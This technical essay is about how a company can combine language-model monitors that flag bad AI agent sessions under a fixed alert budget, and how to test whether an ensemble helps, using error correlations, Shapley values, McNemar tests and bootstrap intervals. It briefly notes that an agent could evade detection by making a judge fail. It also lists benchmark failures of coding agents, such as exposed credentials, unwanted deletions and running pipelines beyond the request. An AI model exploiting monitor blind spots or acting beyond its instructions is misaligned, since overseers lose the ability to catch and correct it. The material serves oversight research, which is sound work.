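A judge may refuse to assess a session, run out of time, or receive a transcript too long to read. If the company leaves such sessions unflagged, an agent or user who learned to make the judge fail could evade detection. Counting each failure as an alert prevents this, but if the judge refused 1% of sessions, those 100 refusals would take up half the alert budget.

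*Detection of Hate and Threat in Digital Forensics* (2026) takes a third approach with evidence that may include an image, text within the image and a written report. It leaves a missing source out of the combined score so that the gap doesn't count against the item. This is reasonable, but scores from different numbers of detectors are not directly comparable, because an average of two scores varies more than an average of three. If the standard scores are independent and normally distributed, about 0.5% of harmless sessions would exceed an average of 1.5 with three detectors, and about 1.7% with two. Sessions missing one score would therefore have more than three times the false alarm rate. Under the OR rule, sessions with a missing score would instead raise fewer false alarms, because they have fewer chances to be flagged. The company can correct both biases by ranking each session against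 harmless sessions that lack the same output.

If the company has enough labels, it can treat "no answer" as an output with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose 5 of the 100 sessions that the judge refuses are bad. The ratio is

(5 ÷ 100) ÷ (95 ÷ 9,900) ≈ 5.2

A refusal is then evidence that something is wrong, but weaker evidence than a flag from B alone, which has a ratio of 11.4. Without other evidence, sessions where the judge refused would not make the top 200. If A also flagged some of these sessions, the company would need to count that combination separately. The refusal rate may change whenever the judge's developer updates the model, so the company should recount refusals after each update.

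## Choosing which monitors to combine

A company that already runs monitor A may have several candidates for a second monitor. It can go wrong by picking the most accurate candidate, and also by picking the one least similar to A. Suppose it has three candidates, each raising 200 alerts a day:

| Candidate | Bad sessions caught | Of those, missed by A | Correlation of misses with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
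| Near-copy of A | 60 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Monitor B | 50 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Random flags | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The near-copy has the highest catch rate but finds almost nothing that A misses. The random monitor's misses are unrelated to A's, but only because it misses nearly everything. B is the best partner because it is fairly accurate and half of its misses are sessions that A catches.

### Measuring shared mistakes

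The last column is a correlation of errors. If a and b are the shares of bad sessions that two monitors miss, and c is the share that both miss, then

correlation of errors = (c − a × b) ÷ √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

Monitor A misses 40% of bad sessions, monitor B misses 50%, and 25% are missed by both. If their misses were unrelated, this overlap would be 20%. The correlation between their misses is the 0.05 difference divided by 0.245, the product of their standard deviations. This gives 0.20, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard error is roughly 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of bad sessions. It is 0.10 with 100 bad sessions and 0.045 with 500, so a small test set isn't enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.3.

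The same formula gives a correlation of 0.13 for false alarms on harmless sessions. A and B share 20 false alarms, compared with about two for unrelated monitors. The correlation is still low because, when errors are rare, it stays small unless most of them coincide. The company should therefore look at the counts as well.

Simple agreement is a poor substitute because accurate monitors agree whenever both are right. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of cases even if their mistakes are unrelated. A and B agree on 97.1% of sessions, but they would agree on 96.3% by chance. An older measure that Goel and colleagues build on, called error consistency, corrects for this:

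(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Pooling bad and harmless sessions gives a correlation of 0.22 between A's errors and B's. This is higher than the correlation on bad sessions (0.20) or on harmless ones (0.13), because both monitors make far more errors on bad sessions. Pooling makes that shared difficulty look like a similarity between the monitors, so the company should calculate the correlation separately for each group.

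Correlating the monitors' raw scores causes a larger distortion. Suppose two monitors both score bad sessions d standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, and their errors are unrelated. If a share p of the sessions is bad, their scores still have a correlation of

p(1 − p)d² ÷ (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

With d = 3, the correlation is 0.69 on a test set where half the sessions are bad, and 0.08 on traffic where 1% are. A company that rejected highly correlated pairs on the test set would therefore reject an ideal combination. To avoid this, it can subtract each monitor's average score for bad sessions from its scores on bad sessions, do the same for harmless sessions, and correlate what remains.

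### How often language models err together

Many candidates for an ensemble are language-model judges, and there is good evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between accurate models from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

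This measure doesn't carry over directly to monitors because they have only two possible verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong about a session must have given the same verdict. The correlation of errors is more useful here because it measures how often two monitors are wrong about the same session.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used that correlation to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth:

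effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been unrelated. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

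A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for e-commerce, found error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, but it reports that the panel outperformed every individual configuration. The formula for effective votes accounts for how much the judges' errors overlap, but not for how accurate each judge is.

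Newer models from different developers can make even more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on the RewardBench dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Hard items don't seem to explain the similarity, because controlling for each item's difficulty for smaller models barely changed the correlation among leading models.

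Leading models and smaller open-weight models (whose developers publish the parameters) had much less in common, with a correlation of only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues therefore combined six leading models with five smaller ones:

| | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, six leading models | 89% | 68% |
| Average accuracy, five smaller models | 66% | 65% |
| Majority of GPT, Claude and Grok | 93.3% | 68.0% |
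| Majority of all eleven | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The mixed panel did better on the dataset where the smaller models were nearly as accurate as the leading ones, and worse where they were far less accurate. This would be expected if a different view helps only when it comes from a competent monitor. However, the gaps were about seven of 400 pairs and ten of 300, so either could be due to chance. Studies of monitor ensembles also disagree on what causes the gain. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* credits diversity, while Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, credits the skill of individual monitors.

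### Sixteen judges of coding agents

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) compared 16 language models as judges of coding agents. The 2,904 trajectories, or records of agents' work, covered five types of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and broader safety and security problems. An AI editor inserted the failures into real coding sessions, and a filter removed implausible results. Each judge read a whole trajectory with a guide to the relevant type of failure and scored severity from 1 to 10.

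Apollo compared these scores with reference labels that were also made by models. Several models, given information about the inserted failure, scored and corrected each trajectory in stages. Apollo refined this process until its results matched the staff's view in 99 of the 100 cases they checked.

Averaging the scores of different models consistently beat running one model several times and averaging those. Repeated runs cancel a judge's random variation but not its consistent biases, whereas different judges' biases can partly offset each other. Two of Apollo's examples show how this works:

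| What the agent did | Reference | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a full production pipeline when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Committed a website token that is public by design | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.5 gave both trajectories a 7, so its scores don't rank one above the other. The average does, although it is still about two points off for each.

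Apollo measured each judge's error as the reference score minus the judge's score. These errors correlated at up to 0.78 within the Claude family and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. The best pairs and trios all combined models from different developers.

Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of these correlations, because a wrong label gives every judge that scores the trajectory correctly the same apparent error. If the reference were as noisy as the judges, two judges with unrelated errors would still show a correlation of 0.5. But wrong labels should affect all pairs about equally, so they can't easily explain why some families were more alike than others.

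Combining monitors improved the ranking only slightly. Opus 4.8, the best single judge, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and then adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo calls the gain an upper bound because it chose the best sets using the same trajectories it scored them on, and 16 models give 560 possible trios. The reference may also favour mixed ensembles, since it combines the judgements of several models.

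This study doesn't show whether an ensemble would catch more bad sessions under a fixed alert budget. Apollo measured how well judges graded severity across the whole scale, but only the top-ranked sessions use up the budget. The trajectories also contained failures inserted on purpose, so they don't show how many sessions from ordinary traffic would push bad ones out of the top 200. Averaging most clearly improved how close scores came to the reference, but the order of the sessions matters more under a fixed budget.

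### What each monitor contributes

Once the company has an ensemble, it may want to know which members to keep. The simplest test is to remove one monitor and reset the others' thresholds so that they use the whole budget again:

leave-one-out value = catches with every monitor − catches without this one

At 200 alerts, A and B together catch 63 bad sessions and A alone catches 60, so B's value is 3. This is much lower than B's 15 exclusive catches at frozen thresholds, because without B the company can give B's alerts to A. The value can also be negative. In Karne's test of request monitors at a 1% false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 31 more harmful requests alone than together with the other six monitors.

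Like a count of exclusive catches, leave-one-out fails when two monitors do the same job. If monitor C is an exact copy of B, the possible ensembles catch these numbers with 200 alerts:

| Monitors | Bad sessions caught |
|---|---|
| None (200 random sessions) | 2 |
| A | 60 |
| B, C, or both | 50 |
| A with B, C, or both | 63 |

B and C each have a leave-one-out value of zero, but removing both would cost three catches a day.

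Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar problem in teams of AI agents. In a team that answered medical questions, they badly corrupted each agent's work in turn. The agent that assessed risks accounted for 35% of the combined loss in score. When they removed agents instead, that agent accounted for only 5%. The other agents could probably reconstruct a missing assessment more easily than they could correct a wrong one.

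The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides credit differently. It assumes that monitors join the ensemble one at a time and averages each monitor's gain over every possible order. Three monitors can join in six orders. B comes first in two of them and raises the catches from 2 to 50, a gain of 48. In one order it joins A before C does and adds 3. In the other three, C is already there and B adds nothing. B's value is therefore

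(2 × 48 + 3) ÷ 6 = 16.5

| Monitor | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 28 |
| B | 0 | 16.5 |
| C | 0 | 16.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 61, the ensemble's gain over opening 200 random sessions. *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) proposed using such values to decide which classifiers to keep. A classifier that adds nothing to any combination gets a value of zero, and two that contribute equally get equal values.

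Equal credit is fair to B and C, but it doesn't show that the company can drop one of them without losing any catches. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) shows that a fully redundant model can have a positive Shapley value, and concludes that the method is for sharing rewards rather than finding models to remove. B's 16.5 is also misleading because almost all of it comes from orders in which B joins first, whereas this company already has A. If A always joins first, B and C are worth 1.5 catches each.

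Both methods do better than judging a monitor by how well it scores on its own. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) measured leave-one-out values for language models that answered questions or wrote code together. How well a model did alone had no significant relation to how much it added in 12 of 15 pairings of a model group with a type of teamwork, and only a weak relation in the other three. The models worked together through methods such as debate and routing, so the result may not hold for monitors under an alert budget.

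Feng and colleagues used leave-one-out because full Shapley values require a result for every possible subset, and each result meant rerunning a whole system of models. When monitors score sessions separately, the company can store their scores and test another subset by combining those scores and resetting the thresholds, without rerunning the monitors. Seven monitors form only 127 subsets, so the company can compare all of them directly and see that A with B does as well as A with B and C.

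### Picking the best of many ensembles

When every subset of monitors is compared, the highest score usually overestimates how good that subset is, because the score is partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best. When the models chose between versions using the same 16 test items, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

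Their model also gives the size of the effect for a single choice. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's score is too high on average by

κ × √(p(1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ n)

Here p is the true catch rate, n is the number of bad sessions in the test, and r is the correlation between the candidates' measured catch rates. Chance variation that raises or lowers all the measured rates together doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, so a high r reduces the error. κ is the expected maximum of a set of random draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per candidate.

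Suppose the company has ten monitors, which can form 120 trios, and every trio really catches 60% of bad sessions, no more than A alone. With r = 0.6, the best trio's catch rate would be too high by:

| | κ | 100 bad sessions | 500 bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 3 trios planned in advance | 0.85 | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Best of all 120 trios | 2.57 | 8.0 points | 3.6 points |

Adding B to A truly gains three catches per hundred bad sessions at 200 alerts. A search through all 120 trios could show a larger gain by chance, even if none of them was better than A. If the company picks the best single monitor on the same sessions, it will overestimate the baseline in the same way. If ten equally good monitors had a correlation of 0.2, the highest-scoring one's catch rate would be overestimated by about three percentage points with 500 bad sessions.

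Choosing the ensemble on one half of the labelled sessions and scoring it on the other, as with thresholds, avoids the winner's curse. But *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that this leaves less data for each step and so widens the margin of error. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the loss. A nested procedure extends this idea to several parts:

1. Divide the labelled sessions into five parts, with all sessions from one project in the same part.
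2. Set one part aside. Use the other four to choose the best ensemble and the best single monitor at 200 alerts. To compare candidates, divide these four parts again, so that thresholds and weights learned on some sessions are scored on others.
3. Fit the two winners' thresholds and weights on all four parts, freeze them, and count their catches and alerts on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts set aside, then add up the five sets of counts.
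5. Choose the ensemble to deploy by applying the same selection method to all the sessions, and report the total from step 4 as the estimate of its performance.

The company shouldn't report the highest score from step 5, because that would bring back the winner's curse. The total from step 4 describes the method of choosing rather than any one ensemble, since each round may pick a different one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for developers who tune a system on a benchmark and deploy the version that scored best. It uses repeated splits to estimate how well a fixed shortlist and a rule for choosing from it will perform on new cases. If the five rounds pick different ensembles with similar results, the company has little reason to prefer one for its catches and can choose the cheapest.

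Fresh sessions remove the bias but not the chance error. When Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions on 64 items not used in the selection, the estimated gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about six points, twice the three-point gain the company hopes to detect.

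## Testing whether the gain could be chance

At matched thresholds, the ensemble of A and B catches 63 of the 100 bad sessions and A alone catches 60. Another 100 bad sessions might have put A ahead. Both candidates scored the same sessions, so the company can sort the bad ones by which candidate caught them:

| | A catches | A misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble catches | 52 | 11 |
| Ensemble misses | 8 | 29 |

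The 52 sessions that both catch and the 29 that both miss affect the two catch rates equally, so the difference between the rates comes entirely from the other 19, which statisticians call discordant.

McNemar's test uses only those 19. If the candidates were equally good, each discordant session would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of eight or fewer heads in 19 tosses is

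(1 + 19 + 171 + … + 75,582) ÷ 2¹⁹ = 169,766 ÷ 524,288 ≈ 0.32

Doubling this probability to count equally large leads for A gives a p-value of about 0.65. Two equally good candidates would therefore differ by at least three catches about two times in three. With 19 discordant sessions, p drops below 0.05 only if one candidate wins by at least 15 to 4.

This exact version of the test is rather strict. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant. Seven had it only afterwards and one only before. The exact p-value is 0.070. A "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, gives 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, the mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%, so the paper recommends it over the exact test. The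 ensemble's mid-p value is 0.50, and a win by 14 to 5 would be significant at the 5% level. The company should choose which version to use before it sees the result.

Medical studies usually have to test false positives as well, but with both candidates at exactly 200 alerts, one test covers both.

### How many bad sessions a three-point gain needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each case. A bad session counts as +1 if only the ensemble catches it, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. If d is the discordant share and g the gain, the variance of these values is d − g², or 0.19 − 0.03² = 0.1891. With 100 bad sessions the standard error is

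√(0.1891 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −5.5 to 11.5 points. If the company had tested each candidate on its own 100 bad sessions, the two variances would have added up to 0.473 and the interval would have run from −10.5 to 16.5.

The same variance gives the size of the test set. A result is significant at the 5% level if the measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of samples, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting g equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of bad sessions gives

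n = 2.80² × (d − g²) ÷ g² = 7.84 × 0.1891 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,650

Smaller test sets can detect only larger gains:

| Bad sessions | Gain detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points | 10% |
| 200 | 8.5 points | 16% |
| 500 | 5.4 points | 34% |
| 1,650 | 3 points | 80% |

A test set with one or two hundred bad sessions is therefore nearly useless for judging an ensemble like this one. Even a significant result would mislead, because with 100 bad sessions a measured gain has to reach about nine points to be significant, which is three times the true gain.

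The number of bad sessions needed depends heavily on how often the candidates disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the discordant share, which here is the share of bad sessions that only one of the two candidates catches. For catch rates of 60% and 63%, the limits are 3% and 47%. The company would need about 250 bad sessions at the lower limit and about 4,100 at the upper one. An ensemble that contains A catches most of what A catches, which keeps the discordant share down.

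McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, faced the same uncertainty in a trial of scans for pancreatic cancer. To detect a rise in catch rate from 81% to 90%, they needed 598 patients if the two procedures agreed as little as possible and 186 if they agreed as much as possible. They planned to measure agreement partway through and then recalculate. They warn against putting the interim estimate of agreement straight into the formula, because it is uncertain, and a slightly higher estimate would have given a sample size of −22. The company can also count discordant sessions partway through a test. If it looks only at the total of 19, and not at the split of 11 to 8, it won't know which option is ahead, so it won't be tempted to stop at a convenient moment.

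Few companies have 1,650 labelled failures, but they may be able to get enough from live traffic. McNemar's test doesn't use the bad sessions that both candidates miss, so reviewers only have to read sessions that at least one candidate flags. That is at most 285 sessions a day, made up of A's 200 and up to 85 that only the ensemble flags. At 100 bad sessions a day, the company would pass 1,650 bad sessions in 17 days, with fewer than three extra reviewers. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would take more than five months.

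If a judge's scores vary from run to run, repeated runs also help. In an example with 198 questions, Miller shows that asking each model every question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The company should average the outcomes of the runs (caught or missed) rather than the scores, unless it plans to average scores in deployment, because averaging scores would create a different monitor. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce this noise. Doing so can change the model's average score and even increase the total variance.

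### Twenty attempts at the same task

All these calculations assume that the bad sessions are independent. Suppose the 100 bad sessions come from 100 different tasks, and the company enlarges its test set by having the agent attempt each task 20 times. If the agent misbehaves in the same way every time, and the monitors react in the same way, the ensemble will catch 220 transcripts that A misses, and A will catch 160 that the ensemble misses. McNemar's test on these 380 transcripts gives a p-value of about 0.002. But the company has learned nothing new, because the ensemble still does better on 11 tasks and worse on 8, so the correct p-value is still 0.65.

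Real attempts vary more than this, so the error is usually smaller. Miller compared standard errors that allow for related questions with standard errors that ignore them. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times as large, so the test has about a ninth of the information it seems to have. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the correct standard error was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

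Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, simulated a blood test on 100 pigs with six samples each and calculated 95% confidence intervals for its AUROC. Intervals that ignored the correlation between samples from the same pig contained the true value only 74% to 82% of the time when that correlation was moderate, and 55% to 65% of the time when the samples were almost identical. Intervals based on resampling whole pigs contained the true value about 94% of the time in every case.

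### Resampling tasks and resetting thresholds

Pang and colleagues used the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. It suits monitor comparisons because it can repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of thresholds. The company has one set of labelled sessions for choosing thresholds and another for scoring, with no task in both. It can then proceed as follows:

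1. Draw tasks at random from the first set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Take every session from each task, and count a task twice if it comes up twice. Do the same with the second set.
2. Recalculate the weights so that the sessions in each set again represent a day with 100 bad and 9,900 harmless ones.
3. On the first set, reset A's threshold to 200 alerts and the ensemble's thresholds to a total of 200. If the ensemble uses learned weights, learn them again.
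4. Apply these thresholds to the second set. Record both catch rates, the difference between them, and the number of alerts each candidate raised.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 2,000 times and sort the differences. The 95% interval runs from the 50th lowest to the 50th highest.

Step 3 is easy to leave out because the software runs faster with fixed thresholds, but fixed thresholds ignore how much a threshold varies by chance. At a small budget, this variation matters as much as chance in the bad sessions. With 2,000 harmless sessions, the number above A's threshold, about 28, would typically vary by about five between samples. Each of these sessions represents almost five alerts a day, so the error is about 26 alerts a day. About one in ten alerts at the bottom of A's list is bad, so those 26 would include two or three catches. Chance in 500 bad sessions moves A's catch rate by about two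 points. Some of the threshold error cancels when the company subtracts one catch rate from the other, since the same harmless sessions set both candidates' thresholds, but fixed thresholds would leave out the rest.

The company also has to decide what to resample. If several tasks come from one project and share its code, resampling whole projects is safer. A dozen projects are then too few for a reliable interval, however many sessions they contain. Pang and colleagues also tried resampling pigs and then samples within each pig. The intervals were wider than necessary, and some contained the true value 99% of the time.

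Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used this kind of resampling to compare conditions for eight language-model monitors. The monitors looked for mistakes in 237 solutions to 79 physics questions, three per question, and in some conditions they also saw the correct answer. The researchers drew 79 questions with replacement 2,000 times, kept all the solutions to each question together, and recalculated every result. Seeing an answer presented as correct raised the monitors' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 (95% interval 0.605 to 0.666) to 0.796 (0.760 to 0.832), and the two intervals do not overlap. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases left unflagged.

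They resampled questions but not monitors, because they had picked the eight monitors themselves rather than drawing them from a larger population. Their intervals therefore cover other questions of the same kind but, as they point out, don't cover how another monitor would behave. Similarly, for the invented company, an interval for the gain from adding B doesn't cover a different second monitor, or B after its developer updates the model.

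### One budget or a range of budgets

The test at 200 alerts counts a bad session ranked 200th as a catch and one ranked 201st as a miss. A measure that averages over several thresholds is less sensitive to such chance differences in rank. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under the whole curve. The partial area covers only a chosen range of false positive rates. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) explains that this area equals the average catch rate over the range multiplied by the range's width. For a range from 0 to 1.4%, the company would divide the area by 0.014 to get the average catch rate at thresholds that raise between 0 and about 140 false alarms. A bad session then counts for more the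 higher it ranks, and moving it by one place makes almost no difference.

This doesn't guarantee a more sensitive test. Hillis and Metz (2012), in *An analytic expression for the binormal partial area under the ROC curve*, compared two kinds of MRI scan:

| False positive rate | p-value at that rate | p-value for the partial area from 0 to that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| 10% | 0.078 | 0.040 |
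| 20% | 0.127 | 0.060 |

The partial area has the smaller p-value in every row, apparently because it had a larger difference to detect and not because it was less noisy. The catch rates differed by an average of 10.8 points across false positive rates from 0 to 10%, but by only 8.3 points at 10%. Hillis and Metz also fitted smooth curves to their data, which reduces the noise in the estimate at a single rate too. A company that counts catches directly, without fitting a curve, would gain more from averaging.

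The opposite can also happen. Carrington and colleagues describe McClish's comparison of CT scans read with and without the patient's history. The catch rates differed significantly at a false positive rate of 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* also warns that tests of partial areas can lack power and that their results depend strongly on the range.

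A partial area can also favour an ensemble that does worse at the budget in use. Suppose the company tries another ensemble, which combines A with a monitor that ranks blatant failures very well but pushes subtle ones down the list:

| Alerts | A alone | Other ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 33 |
| 100 | 44 | 49 |
| 150 | 55 | 56 |
| 200 | 60 | 57 |
| Average | 46.5 | 48.8 |

Averaged over budgets from 50 to 200 sessions, the ensemble leads by more than two catches, but reviewers who open 200 sessions would catch three fewer with it. This company's budget is fixed, so it doesn't need that average, which would be more relevant to a company whose budget varied over that range.

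The company can avoid this problem by reporting the alert budgets at which one candidate overtakes the other. McClish (1990), in *Determining a Range of False-positive Rates for Which ROC Curves Differ*, gives a method for finding the false positive rates at which two tests have different catch rates. The company could do something similar with its bootstrap by calculating the difference in catch rates at each budget in every resample. The choice of which candidate to deploy should still depend on the test at 200 alerts.

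### Testing many ensembles

If the company tests 21 pairs of monitors against A at the 5% level, and none of them is truly better or worse, about one will still differ significantly. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so a pair counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 21 = 0.0024. But the company would then need about 3,160 bad sessions instead of 1,650 to detect a three-point gain with 80% power.

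Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni but is better at detecting real differences. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and others may be too. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 21, the next with 0.05 ÷ 20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, which may be enough if the company only wants a shortlist for a second test. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every pair of models in a comparison, so users can't correct only for the results they choose to report.

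Bonferroni is too strict when the candidates resemble each other, as ensembles with shared members do. Two identical ensembles would count as two tests although they offer only one chance of a false result. *Statistical inference for diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple comparisons* (Westphal and Zapf, 2024) tested alternatives that account for this overlap. One resamples patients while keeping all of a patient's test results together, and it controlled the error rate even in small samples. Bonferroni sometimes did not, because it relied on a normal approximation that is inaccurate when there are few cases.

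The company can adapt this to its own bootstrap. In each resample, it subtracts each ensemble's original gain from its resampled gain, which leaves only chance variation, and divides the difference by that ensemble's standard error. It then records the largest result from each resample. To pass the test, an ensemble's original gain divided by its standard error has to exceed the 95th percentile of these recorded values.

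Testing at more budgets or on more kinds of failure also adds comparisons. For example, testing 21 pairs at four budgets makes 84 tests. The simplest solution is to name one ensemble and one budget in advance, test that combination at the full 5% level, and use the other results only to suggest what to test next. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix the inflated score of an ensemble picked for being the best, which has to be scored again on fresh sessions.

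### No gain shown and no gain

The p-value of 0.65 doesn't show that B is useless, because the interval from −5.5 to 11.5 points is compatible with both a harmful second monitor and a very good one. Yeadon and colleagues treat a similar result with the same caution. Showing monitors the answer changed their catch rate by −8.3 points, with an interval from −19.6 to 3.0, among solutions with a correct answer but a mistake in the reasoning. They conclude that there is no evidence of an improvement but that the data don't establish a decline either. The interval also makes an improvement of much more than three points unlikely for these monitors, although it is based on only 24 solutions.

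To show that B adds no worthwhile gain, the company first has to decide how large a gain would be worthwhile. Suppose B has to add at least two catches per hundred bad sessions to justify its running costs. The company can rule B out if the upper 95% limit for the gain is below two points. Because the company is only testing whether the gain is below that margin, the limit is one-sided and lies 1.645 standard errors above the measured gain. In the example, the limit is 10.2 points, so the company can't rule B out. If B truly added nothing and 19% of bad sessions were discordant, the company would need about 2,900 bad sessions for an 80% chance of ruling B out. The company has to fix the two-point margin in advance, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with its bounds. Otherwise, it could widen the margin until the result ruled B out.

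*A Calibrated Instrument* also runs its analysis on two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. The company could do the same with two runs of one judge, each at 200 alerts. If it often found a significant gain for one run over the other, its intervals would be too narrow, perhaps because it had treated related transcripts as independent.

If the company wants B because it detects one rare and severe failure, it may only need to show that the ensemble doesn't lose many ordinary catches. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* notes that they have traditionally run it separately for catch rates and false positives. If the company will accept losing up to two catches per 100 bad sessions, the lower limit for the gain has to be above −2 points.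 In the example it is −4.2, so 100 bad sessions aren't enough to rule out a larger loss, even though the ensemble caught more of them than A did.
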